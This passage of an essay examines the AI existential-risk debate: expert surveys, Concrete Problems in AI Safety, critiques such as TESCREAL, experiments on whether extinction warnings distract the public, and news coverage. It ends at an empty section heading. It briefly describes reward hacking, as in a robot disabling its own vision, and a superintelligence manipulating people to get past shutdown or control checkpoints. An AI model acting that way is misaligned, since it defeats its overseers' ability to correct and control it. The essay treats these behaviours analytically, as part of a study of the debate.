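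The AI100 report was about the effects of AI on a typical North American city up to 2030, in areas such as transport, health care and policing, but its overview began with the long-term question. It described the frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels as fictional and said there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". It also found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind.

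Russell thought this was the first time that serious AI researchers had publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The report gave no argument for the claim, and he suspected "tribalism", an instinct to defend the field against what looked like an attack. Such a defense is close to Gieryn's occasion of autonomy. The report's overview attributed the fear to Hollywood and elsewhere called for removing "overbearing" regulatory obstacles to medical AI.

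Russell may have read too much into one sentence. Someone could doubt that a "race of superhuman robots" like those in films will appear without ruling out superhuman AI. The report also discussed privacy, lost jobs and biased policing at length, which it would be unlikely to do if it were meant to shield the field from criticism. And Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-wrote it, had a substantive argument against Bostrom. Brooks thought that a program clever enough to subvert human society to achieve its goals would have to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell replied that it might understand this and have no reason to care. But even if the report was sincere, it dismissed the possibility of superhuman machines in half a sentence, and its main subject was something else.

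### What Etzioni asked

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter with data. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it honours for sustained contributions to the field. The survey included Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", followed by a single question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

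AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 Fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. None of them expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never arrive.

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September. The headline was that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Of the Fellows, 92.5% had put superintelligence more than 25 years away or ruled it out, and Etzioni argued that anything that far away was beyond the foreseeable horizon. The article's subtitle described the experts as "the people who should really know", and the article quoted an anonymous AAAI Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

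Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They said the survey had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, and that the same numbers would support a headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable. Russell had been one of the respondents and had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. Bostrom also thought that surveys of experts gave too little weight to late arrival dates.

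They added that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had data on the danger, from a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. This evidence was not very strong either, because only 31% of the people Bostrom and a colleague approached, across all the groups they surveyed, had replied.

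Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point, because a researcher's forecast of when superintelligence will arrive cannot show whether that researcher is worried about it. But Etzioni did find that more than nine in ten of the senior researchers who replied did not expect superintelligence within 25 years. Some of them may have left the subject alone for that reason rather than because of stigma, though Etzioni did not ask them. A quarter thought superintelligence would never come, so the AI100 report did not invent that view to defend the field.

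The article fits the monopoly type of boundary-work because it set recognised experts against a philosopher. The comparison with Trump added a personal insult, for which Etzioni apologised in November 2016. He said he agreed with his critics that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and that scientists should judge claims about risk by data, but he maintained that his survey provided such data.

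A later survey by AI Impacts asked researchers about the danger directly, and half of those who replied put the chance that AI would cause extinction, or similarly severe disempowerment, at 5% or more. Dietterich, the former panel member, objected that the survey's wording promoted the idea of an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

### A cleaning robot instead of a superintelligence

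Researchers who took the risk seriously also separated their work from the warnings. In June 2016, six of them, from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, published what became a founding paper of AI safety, the research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. The six included Dario Amodei, who later became head of Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, who in 2026 warned of an irreversible loss of control.

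Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Public discussion had concentrated on extreme scenarios such as superintelligent agents with the wrong objective. They thought researchers did not need such scenarios, which could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Their main example was an office cleaning robot, and they used it to illustrate five problems:

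- It knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way (side effects).
- It gets a reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision (reward hacking).
- It has to decide what to throw away, but can only rarely ask the owners (scalable oversight).
- It tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration).
- It learns habits in an office that are dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

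The robot with its vision switched off has the same fault as Norbert Wiener's bottle factory: both do what they were told rather than what their owners wanted. But the new version gave researchers something to work on. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer could penalise the robot for the distance between the room's present state and its starting state. The robot would then resist every change to the room, including changes made by people. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That works better, except when doing nothing is itself harmful, as when the robot is holding a heavy box and suddenly stops.

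Expansion fits this case best of Gieryn's three occasions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* claimed for machine learning a subject that had belonged mostly to philosophers and futurists, by contrasting its own precision with other people's speculation. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), which introduced the paper on Google's research blog, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". There was also a good reason for the contrast, since anyone with a simulated robot could test a penalty for side effects.

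Krueger credits the paper and the first AI safety workshop at a top machine learning conference with giving the subject some legitimacy. Other researchers became less openly hostile to him, though some hostility remained. When he told strangers that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and then describe their own work on computer vision. The new framing had made AI safety acceptable as a research topic, but a researcher could accept all five problems without thinking about extinction.

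The framing also left out much of what goes wrong when people use AI in practice. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the problems with real cases and looked for aspects the existing categories did not cover. Amodei and colleagues had sorted accidents by the step in the technical design where the mistake occurred, which leaves little room for mistakes a company makes in deciding where to use a system.

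### "AI risk denial"

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, instead placed the sceptics outside the scientific consensus. He had used the term "AI risk denier" since 2015. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) adapted a definition of climate change denial to describe AI risk denial as dismissal or unwarranted doubt "that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk".

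He also collected the insults that critics had used against people like him, including "pseudoscientific", "alchemists" and "crypto-religious", but he called the sceptics "very smart, ethical human beings". He still thought many of them were the "wrong experts". He argued that building AI systems does not make a person an expert on their safety, just as knowing everything about cement does not qualify someone to decide where a building's emergency exits should go. He also compared the AI industry's conflict of interest with that of tobacco and oil companies.

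He had one piece of direct evidence of conflicts of interest. After he and a co-author published a paper on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, some senior researchers contacted them, worried about how such work could affect the development and funding of AI research. This is the clearest sign in these disputes of the motive that Gieryn's theory predicts, though it comes from an opponent's anecdote about unnamed people.

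The comparison with climate denial is weak on its most important point, the expert consensus. Climate scientists reached theirs by measuring something that was already happening, while the consensus Yampolskiy relied on is mainly that of the AI safety community, whose members mostly joined because they already thought the risk was serious. He recognised part of the difficulty and reserved strict "denial" for people who rejected even the risks of existing systems. He accepted the word "skepticism" for doubts about future superintelligence, since nobody could yet test such a machine. But he gave the 2009 panel as an example directly after describing the deniers, although its members had called for research on privacy, malware and the verification of complex systems.

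This is monopoly again, this time by the side giving the warnings. Yampolskiy treated the people who built AI as non-experts because they did not study its dangers, much as the AAAI panel had treated those giving the warnings as non-experts because they did not build AI. Later researchers adopted his vocabulary. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, uses "AI risk skepticism" for doubt about the danger and, like him, compares it with doubt about climate science. It also reports that Yampolskiy put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun put it at effectively zero.

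## Why did critics call this work ideology, religion or pseudoscience, and were they right?

AI researchers had objected mainly that superintelligence was far away. Other critics questioned whether the warnings were scientific. Many of them worked in the humanities, the social sciences or AI ethics (research on current harms of AI such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation). They argued that the warnings were untestable, repeated religious stories about the end of the world, served an ideology or an industry, and distracted people from harm AI was already doing.

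### Testing a prediction about a machine that does not exist

*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a survey of speculation about AI by an artist and scholar, makes the fullest case that warnings of AI catastrophe are untestable. Grba argues that researchers have no precise, agreed definition of intelligence, so they cannot reliably measure how close a machine is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. AGI would also arrive only once, so forecasters have no earlier cases to check their methods against. Grba concludes that these limits undermine most research on AI as an existential risk and leave it with no claim to guide policy.

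Grba also criticises the use of expected value, an outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By this method, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion future lives is worth as much as saving a thousand people for certain. Nobody can measure the probability or count the future lives, so the result depends on the numbers people choose.

That is a good objection to arguments that depend on tiny probabilities, but most warnings about AI don't. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which defends the movements that Grba and others criticise, Brennan points out that people who worry about AI generally expect it well before 2100. Few of them have rearranged their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% may be badly wrong, but a risk that high would matter even to someone who cared only about people alive today.

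The lack of earlier cases is a harder problem. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) responds to it with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after seals in its booster rockets failed in the cold. Engineers had warned against the launch. Price notes that they had no large statistical trials to draw on either, but somebody still had to decide whether to launch. The comparison is limited, because those engineers had designed the rocket's parts and nobody has yet designed a superintelligence. Price concedes that the link between the experts and the dangerous technology is much less direct in AI.

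Researchers can also test some of the smaller claims that a prediction of extinction rests on. For example, they can run experiments to see whether a machine trained with rewards will cheat to get them, as a cleaning robot might by switching off its own vision so that it sees no mess. Finding such cheating would not show that a superintelligence would kill anyone, but repeatedly failing to find it would weaken the case for the prediction.

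Grba's criticism of Nick Bostrom misses Bostrom's argument. Grba sees no reason to believe that software built to pursue a fixed goal would work out for itself what domination is and make that its ultimate purpose. But in Bostrom's argument, the machine keeps its original goal and seeks resources because they help it reach that goal.

### The review of 81 papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for such faults in academic papers. In September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for work that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", or that mentioned rogue or uncontrollable AI. The search produced 188 results after duplicates were removed. They checked the abstracts where these existed and kept 110 papers in English that dealt mainly with existential risk, then cut these to 81 on closer reading. At least two of the three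 reviewers read each paper, using a shared coding sheet.

Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable proportion of the papers defined dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or similar mental states, and that authors tended to assume machines would acquire these. Many papers calculated dates and probabilities. One gave a 5% chance of AGI within a few years, and another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make guesses look like measurements. Almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, data, investment and politics. The reviewers concluded that these futures were "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones, and that policymakers need not give them priority.

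Relying on machine consciousness is a less serious fault than leaving out chips and investment. The warnings don't require conscious machines, and Norbert Wiener's bottle factory wasn't conscious, so a paper that makes this weak assumption could drop it. But a shortage of chips or investment could delay a dangerous system for years or determine who controls it.

The philosopher David Thorstad is an exception in the review, and his argument bears on the charge of untestability. He disputed the intelligence explosion by arguing that growth in hardware was slowing and research was becoming less productive. Whether or not he read the trends correctly, he was arguing from evidence. Critics who accept such evidence against the intelligence explosion can't consistently call the claim untestable.

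Bareis and colleagues describe their findings with words such as "many" and "almost no" rather than counts, so readers cannot tell whether 20 papers or 50 assumed conscious machines. Their search terms also favoured papers that mentioned extinction by name, so the search would miss a technical paper on robots that cheat unless it used that vocabulary. The databases exclude the blogs and many of the books in which much of the debate took place, and the search ended more than two years ago.

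Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critical scholars seem to publish in places these databases do not cover, so part of the one-sidedness they found may come from the databases. *AI going rogue?* (2026), a summary on the website of their university, Fribourg, reports "a complete lack of interdisciplinarity", but the paper describes several exceptions.

The review is good evidence that a lot of published work on existential risk was careless. It is much weaker evidence that the risk is implausible, because the reviewers examined the papers' assumptions and rhetoric, not AI systems.

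### Paradise and doom

Grba observes that many accounts of superintelligence would mean the same thing if "deity" replaced "superintelligence". Others call the singularity "the rapture of the geeks". The religious comparison is more than an insult if it explains why people believe in the danger. In Christian tradition the apocalypse is a promise as well as a threat, because God destroys a corrupt world to make a perfect one.

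Writing about superintelligence often predicts that AGI will solve all our problems if it has the right values and that doom is the default if it doesn't. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises a paper in which Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be part of the movements concerned, point out that prominent figures make both predictions. Anyone who accepts them gets a purpose, a community and a part in saving the world. If people believe the predictions for those reasons, their confidence is weak evidence about AI.

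Bareis and colleagues add that the story of a sudden takeover creates pressure to act before a point of no return. They found few papers that examined such effects. One exception was by the anthropologist Beth Singler, who argues that narratives of "AI apocalypticism" already affect how people understand themselves. They could do so whether or not the apocalypse comes. Anthropologists can study what people fear and how that fear spreads, but finding out whether a machine would resist being switched off takes a different kind of study.

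Brennan replies that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving this world, and that if working together for a better one makes a community a religion, "I'm all for religion". That answers the suggestion that the movement is sinister, but not the worry about biased belief. A better answer is that warnings of real dangers can also sound religious. People who warned of nuclear war after 1945, when the bombs already existed, also described the end of civilisation, a short time in which to prevent it and a duty to act.

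The comparison with religion suits Ray Kurzweil, who promised indefinite life, but hardly applies to Wiener, who offered nobody salvation. According to Bart Selman, many AI researchers changed their minds about the danger once machine perception began to work. If belief in the danger came mostly from a need for meaning, technical progress should have had little effect on it.

### The TESCREAL bundle

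Gebru and Torres also gave the charge of ideology its best-known form. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they consider closely related:

- Transhumanism, to which Gebru and Torres connect the other six.
- Extropianism, the branch of transhumanism whose mailing list discussed AI in the 1990s.
- Singularitarianism, the belief that people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
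- Cosmism, which in its modern form shares the Extropians' hope of spreading new kinds of minds through space.
- Rationalism, meaning the community around the website LessWrong.
- Effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with given resources, and a main source of funds for AI safety.
- Longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

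In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces both AI's boosters and its "doomers", a mostly dismissive label for people who think catastrophe likely, to the TESCREAL bundle of movements. Gebru and Torres argue that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism and that their discriminatory attitudes survive in the later movements, for example in a preoccupation with IQ. In their account, billionaires sympathetic to the bundle then put tens of billions of dollars into it, which helped make AGI a goal of the industry. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups while their makers use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

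Some of the history is well documented. Grba cites a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in 1996 and apologised for in 2023, and a 2002 paper in which Bostrom discussed the eugenicists' fear that less intelligent people might outbreed the rest. This is a reason to examine Bostrom's ideas about which futures are desirable, but it doesn't affect whether a machine with a badly chosen goal would resist correction.

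Brennan accepts that the seven movements share premises, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will do much to determine the future. But people can share premises and still disagree about almost everything else, as Republicans and Democrats do while both accepting liberal democracy. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects AGI to wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Gebru and Torres also place in the bundle, thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. An effective altruist may worry about AI but reject transhumanism.

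Treating the bundle as one position leads to mistakes. For example, Bareis and colleagues write that ties between Andreessen, Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential risk "agenda" to the centre of American policymaking, but Andreessen has been one of its most vocal opponents.

Torres has a stronger argument against longtermism, which holds that the worst part of an AI apocalypse would be the trillions of people who were never born. Torres fears that valuing the future so highly could justify neglecting or harming people now. Brennan replies that large funders in effective altruism also support charities for people alive today, and that caring about climate change requires some concern for future generations. Neither point fully removes the danger of letting trillions of hypothetical people outweigh everyone alive today. But someone can reject longtermism entirely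 and still object to an AI catastrophe because it would kill eight billion people.

Gebru and Torres argue that AGI is dangerous to build. They say nobody can design proper tests for a system meant to do everything, because nobody can specify what it should and should not do. They want developers to build systems with a defined purpose instead. Their reasons are very different from Yudkowsky's, but they agree with him that companies should not be trying to build AGI.

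### A community that checks its own work

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues make a more careful version of the charge by looking at how the field produces knowledge. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of deciding what is true, and examine four places where it forms: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

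Ahmed and colleagues use the example of an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, chooses a career in AI on the advice of people in the movement, and keeps up with research through its forums. Donors from the same movement often pay for the work. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund gave a large sum, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company then went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues think outsiders need to understand this mixture of moral conviction and claims to knowledge before they can evaluate the claims.

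The critics have identified a real weakness. A hundred similar estimates of the risk from people who read the same forum are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent estimates. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related complaint, that people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems. Critics can have the same weakness. Grba, for example, relies repeatedly on Torres for claims about effective altruism.

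The charge that the warnings serve industry is harder to establish. Grba argues that companies stress the danger of AGI to suggest that only large, responsible firms should be allowed to build it. Companies may well do this, but a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. The profit motive also doesn't explain why people with no AI company to promote, including Wiener and I. J. Good, gave such warnings decades earlier.

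### "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday"

Many critics cared less about whether superintelligence was possible than about what people neglected while they discussed it. After Hinton left Google in May 2023 and warned about AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged readers to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems. The following month, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* took the same side.

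The editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete for one, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. They said it also allows a homogeneous group of executives and technologists to dominate the conversation. The editorial ended by contrasting "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk with serious discussion of actual risks.

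Price, who co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, first replied in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). In the fuller 2024 version, he argued that the editors had ignored a basic rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals apply this rule when they treat many people for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be false alarms, because missing a real one is far worse.

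The burden of proof is therefore heavier for those who dismiss an extinction risk. They need to be extremely confident that it is negligible, while those who ask for attention to it need to show only that it is not. Price thought *Nature* could not have had the expertise to be that confident. He suggested the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. For comparison, NASA's managers had said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 shuttle launches, while engineers put the real risk at about one in 100.

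An obvious objection is that this rule would forbid almost anything if somebody described a large enough disaster it might cause, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true, but the argument then depends on estimates whose reliability Grba and Bareis question. The aviation figure is also hard to apply, because Price doesn't say whether the equivalent of a flight is a year, a new model or the whole future of AI.

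Still, Price's point is enough to defeat the editorial's dismissal, because doubts about an estimate of 10% do not justify treating the true figure as zero. The rule is much less helpful for deciding what to do next. Studying a possible danger takes little effort, like running a test in an emergency room, but halting a useful technology means giving up its benefits and needs a stronger case.

### Does fear of extinction distract people?

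*Nature*'s objection would hold if talk of extinction did draw concern away from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this as a formal argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first premise is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate debate, allows companies to direct attention to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for it. The second is that these effects distract people from current harms.

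Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI, for instance, rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT's success is the simpler explanation, since it would have both attracted investors and worried people about the risk. They also note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Public interest in AI ethics, as measured by web searches, held steady or grew.

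They concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased material from training data, for example, may greatly reduce discrimination but do little to prevent extinction. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Much of their evidence shows only that both kinds of concern rose together, and present harms might have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

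Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether warnings of existential risk make people less concerned about immediate harms. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single style so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

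Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. As intended, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction charge is right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table gives the changes Hoes and Gilardi found, with p-values adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested.

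| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | not measured | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Capability (1 to 10) | not measured | not measured | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Only one of the seven results suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. The effect did not reappear in the larger third study, but that study had no British participants, so it does not rule out a difference between the two countries. Every group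 in the third study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make the public forget about bias or job losses, but they cannot show what years of such coverage would do. They also measured public opinion, while *Nature* was at least as worried about who gets to speak and what governments regulate. Even if voters can worry about both kinds of harm, a legislature has limited time to address them.

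A later test of messages with 1,063 people suggests that warnings of extinction affect the public less than critics feared. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), written for campaigners who want more public engagement with AI, reports that these warnings have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

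### Grounds for excluding a subject

Swoboda and colleagues examine two other popular objections, both about the danger itself. The Argument from Human Frailty holds that AI threatens us only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, malice and poor regulation. On this view, we already have good reasons to reduce those failings, so we have little need to devote many resources to scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues answer that working out which failings matter most may require studying those scenarios. They add that if every technological disaster counts as involving some human failing, the argument is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

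According to the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, people would have several chances to prevent a catastrophe. They could decline to build a superintelligence, keep control of the resources it needs, refuse it access to weapons, or switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work, because a superintelligence could manipulate people and markets to get what it needed.

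Their reply depends on defining a superintelligence as a system that exceeds humans in virtually every domain, including persuasion. They infer that such a system would probably get past human controls. This argument applies to a machine with all those abilities, but a real system might be brilliant at mathematics and poor at deceiving its operators. The first checkpoint is easier to defend, and the people who signed the 2023 call for a pause in AI development also relied on it.

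Both objections could be correct, and both are part of the subject, because nobody can say which checkpoints would work without studying what might get past them.

Critics could justify excluding the whole subject only with an objection that applied to every serious version of the warning. Phrenology came close to deserving such exclusion when its defender George Combe dismissed William Hamilton's measurements as irrelevant. Most of the faults critics found in work on AI risk are easier to separate from its central claim. An author can raise Wiener's problem of a machine that pursues the wrong purpose without invoking conscious machines, trillions of future people or promises of immortality.

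Untestability comes closest to justifying exclusion. If no step of the argument could ever be tested against evidence, critics could fairly say that the subject was not yet a science, though governments would still have to think about it, as they plan for wars that nobody has fought. Insularity is instead a reason for more engagement, because a community that mostly checks its own work needs more outside reviewers. Bareis and colleagues found that the community neglects chips, ownership and politics, a gap that social scientists are well placed to fill. They are less likely to do so if their colleagues regard the whole subject as pseudoscience.

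## What part did news media and online platforms play?

Many people have met the idea of an AI catastrophe only in the news or online, often beside a picture of a robot. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, reports that many technologists privately call this coverage relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". Nielsen, however, argues that reporters too often believe what companies tell them.

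Both complaints could be fair, because they concern different features of a story. A story can use film imagery or have a worried tone without mentioning existential risk. An article with a Terminator photograph may be a cheerful report on warehouse robots, and a gloomy article may be about cheating in exams. Most studies measure only one or two of these three features.

### How much of the news was about catastrophe

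*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) provides the longest record of AI news coverage. Eric Horvitz had co-chaired the 2009 panel that doubted people would lose control of AI. He and Fast searched more than 3 million articles that the *New York Times* published between 1986 and 2016, and found about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated its attitude to AI and marked any hopes or concerns it expressed.

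Loss of control came up only 231 times in thirty years. That count may be too high, because a paragraph was included if even one worker marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. Still, as a share of articles about AI, loss of control became more than three times as common as it had been in the 1980s.

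They also looked at the subject keywords that the newspaper attached to its articles. The link between AI and "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s, when the Extropians' mailing list had just begun and its members were little known. In 2010–2015, "doomsday" was among the keywords most closely associated with AI.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The study used the language model GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 articles that reported a negative impact and to sort the impacts into categories. About half of these articles mentioned societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third mentioned legal risks and threats to people's rights, such as discrimination. Existential risk appeared in 7.24%,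 or about 1,180 articles, just under 3% of the whole collection. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

These figures are rough. Allaham and colleagues sorted 1,060 impacts by hand and found that the model had put 14.6% of them in a plainly wrong category. They also counted help with building biological weapons under "content safety", so their existential category misses part of AI catastrophic risk. Still, the error would have to be enormous for extinction to have dominated the news. That weakens the charge that talk of extinction crowded out present harms, at least in number of articles. But counting articles doesn't measure their influence, and a few front-page stories could have had more than hundreds of short reports.

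### Hopeful or worried?

For most of the period, coverage of AI was mainly hopeful. Fast and Horvitz found two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones. In a 2018 study of British news that Nielsen describes, nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) examined 22,230 articles and also found a generally positive tone, though both positive and negative language increased after 2022.

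OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared the six months before the release with the six months after, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. The average number of articles a month rose from 132 to 842. They used software to label the situation each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the warning label became three times as frequent relative to other labels.

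Two people then read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from specific problems such as fraud, but sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13–16% of the sample to 28–30.5%, depending on the reader.

These numbers do not show how much existential risk contributed, because an unspecified threat is not necessarily extinction. The articles run only to 31 May 2023, one day after Hinton and hundreds of others published their statement on extinction, so the change in tone began before that statement could have caused it.

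Results also vary with the type of newspaper. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) scored 1,682 headlines from ten European and American newspapers for "AI anxiety", using features such as humanlike descriptions of AI and signs of clickbait. After ChatGPT's release, the average score rose by 61% in regional papers but fell by 7% in national ones. Readers of the *Manchester Evening News* may therefore have formed quite a different impression of AI from readers of *Le Monde*.

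Even a real difference in tone may have little to do with AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had two language models state the moral of each story, as if it were a fable. North American morals leaned towards caution, with keywords such as "skepticism", "risk" and "greed", while those from other regions emphasized progress and cooperation more.

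Piper and Pearman then looked at 4,000 of the same newspapers' articles that were not mainly about AI. North American coverage of most subjects was more negative than coverage elsewhere, but its AI stories were slightly less negative than the rest of its news. The estimated chance that a North American article was negative was 33.1% for AI stories and 40.8% for the others. Adjusting for how negative each article was shrank the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0.

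Adjusting for negativity may remove too much. A story about a dangerous AI system is negative because of the danger, so the adjustment also removes some real concern about AI. The comparison with other news does not have this problem, and it is a good reason not to treat a worried article as evidence of special alarm about AI.

### The Terminator

In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends humanoid robots to kill the survivors. Stills from the series became a familiar illustration for articles about AI. They don't fit Wiener's or Bostrom's argument well, because both argued that a machine with a badly chosen goal could be dangerous even if it didn't hate people or have a robot body.

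News media do illustrate AI articles with robots, but this may be less common than critics think. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined all 818 pictures that six German quality newspapers and magazines printed with articles on AI in 2019 and in the year after ChatGPT's release. People were the most common subject in both periods, at about 45% of the objects shown, while the share of robots fell from 16% to 7%. The 668 pictures from the later period showed 67 robots, nearly all of them humanoid. The text of German coverage also had little to do with films. In *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*, Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski (2022) sorted 4,968 articles from 2018 to 2021 by topic and found that business was the dominant one.

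Other outlets may differ. An earlier automated analysis, reviewed by Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, found that robots were the most common type of image in articles on the website AI Topics and became more common between 2015 and 2019.

An average over all AI news can also hide how articles about AI's dangers were illustrated. *Robots and Code*, a case study of German news, reports that robots, androids and other science-fiction visuals appear particularly in descriptions of the dangers AI might pose to humanity. If that holds generally, a warning about extinction was much more likely to be illustrated with a robot than a report on a new product was. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happened, and the larger German study sorted its robot pictures by the type of AI in the article, not by whether the article was about danger.

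Journalists often had little choice in how they illustrated stories about AI. An Oxford researcher interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* said that most newsrooms rely on stock photographs, and that photo libraries offer mainly blue brains, cyborgs and robots touching screens of code.

### Who brought the films in?

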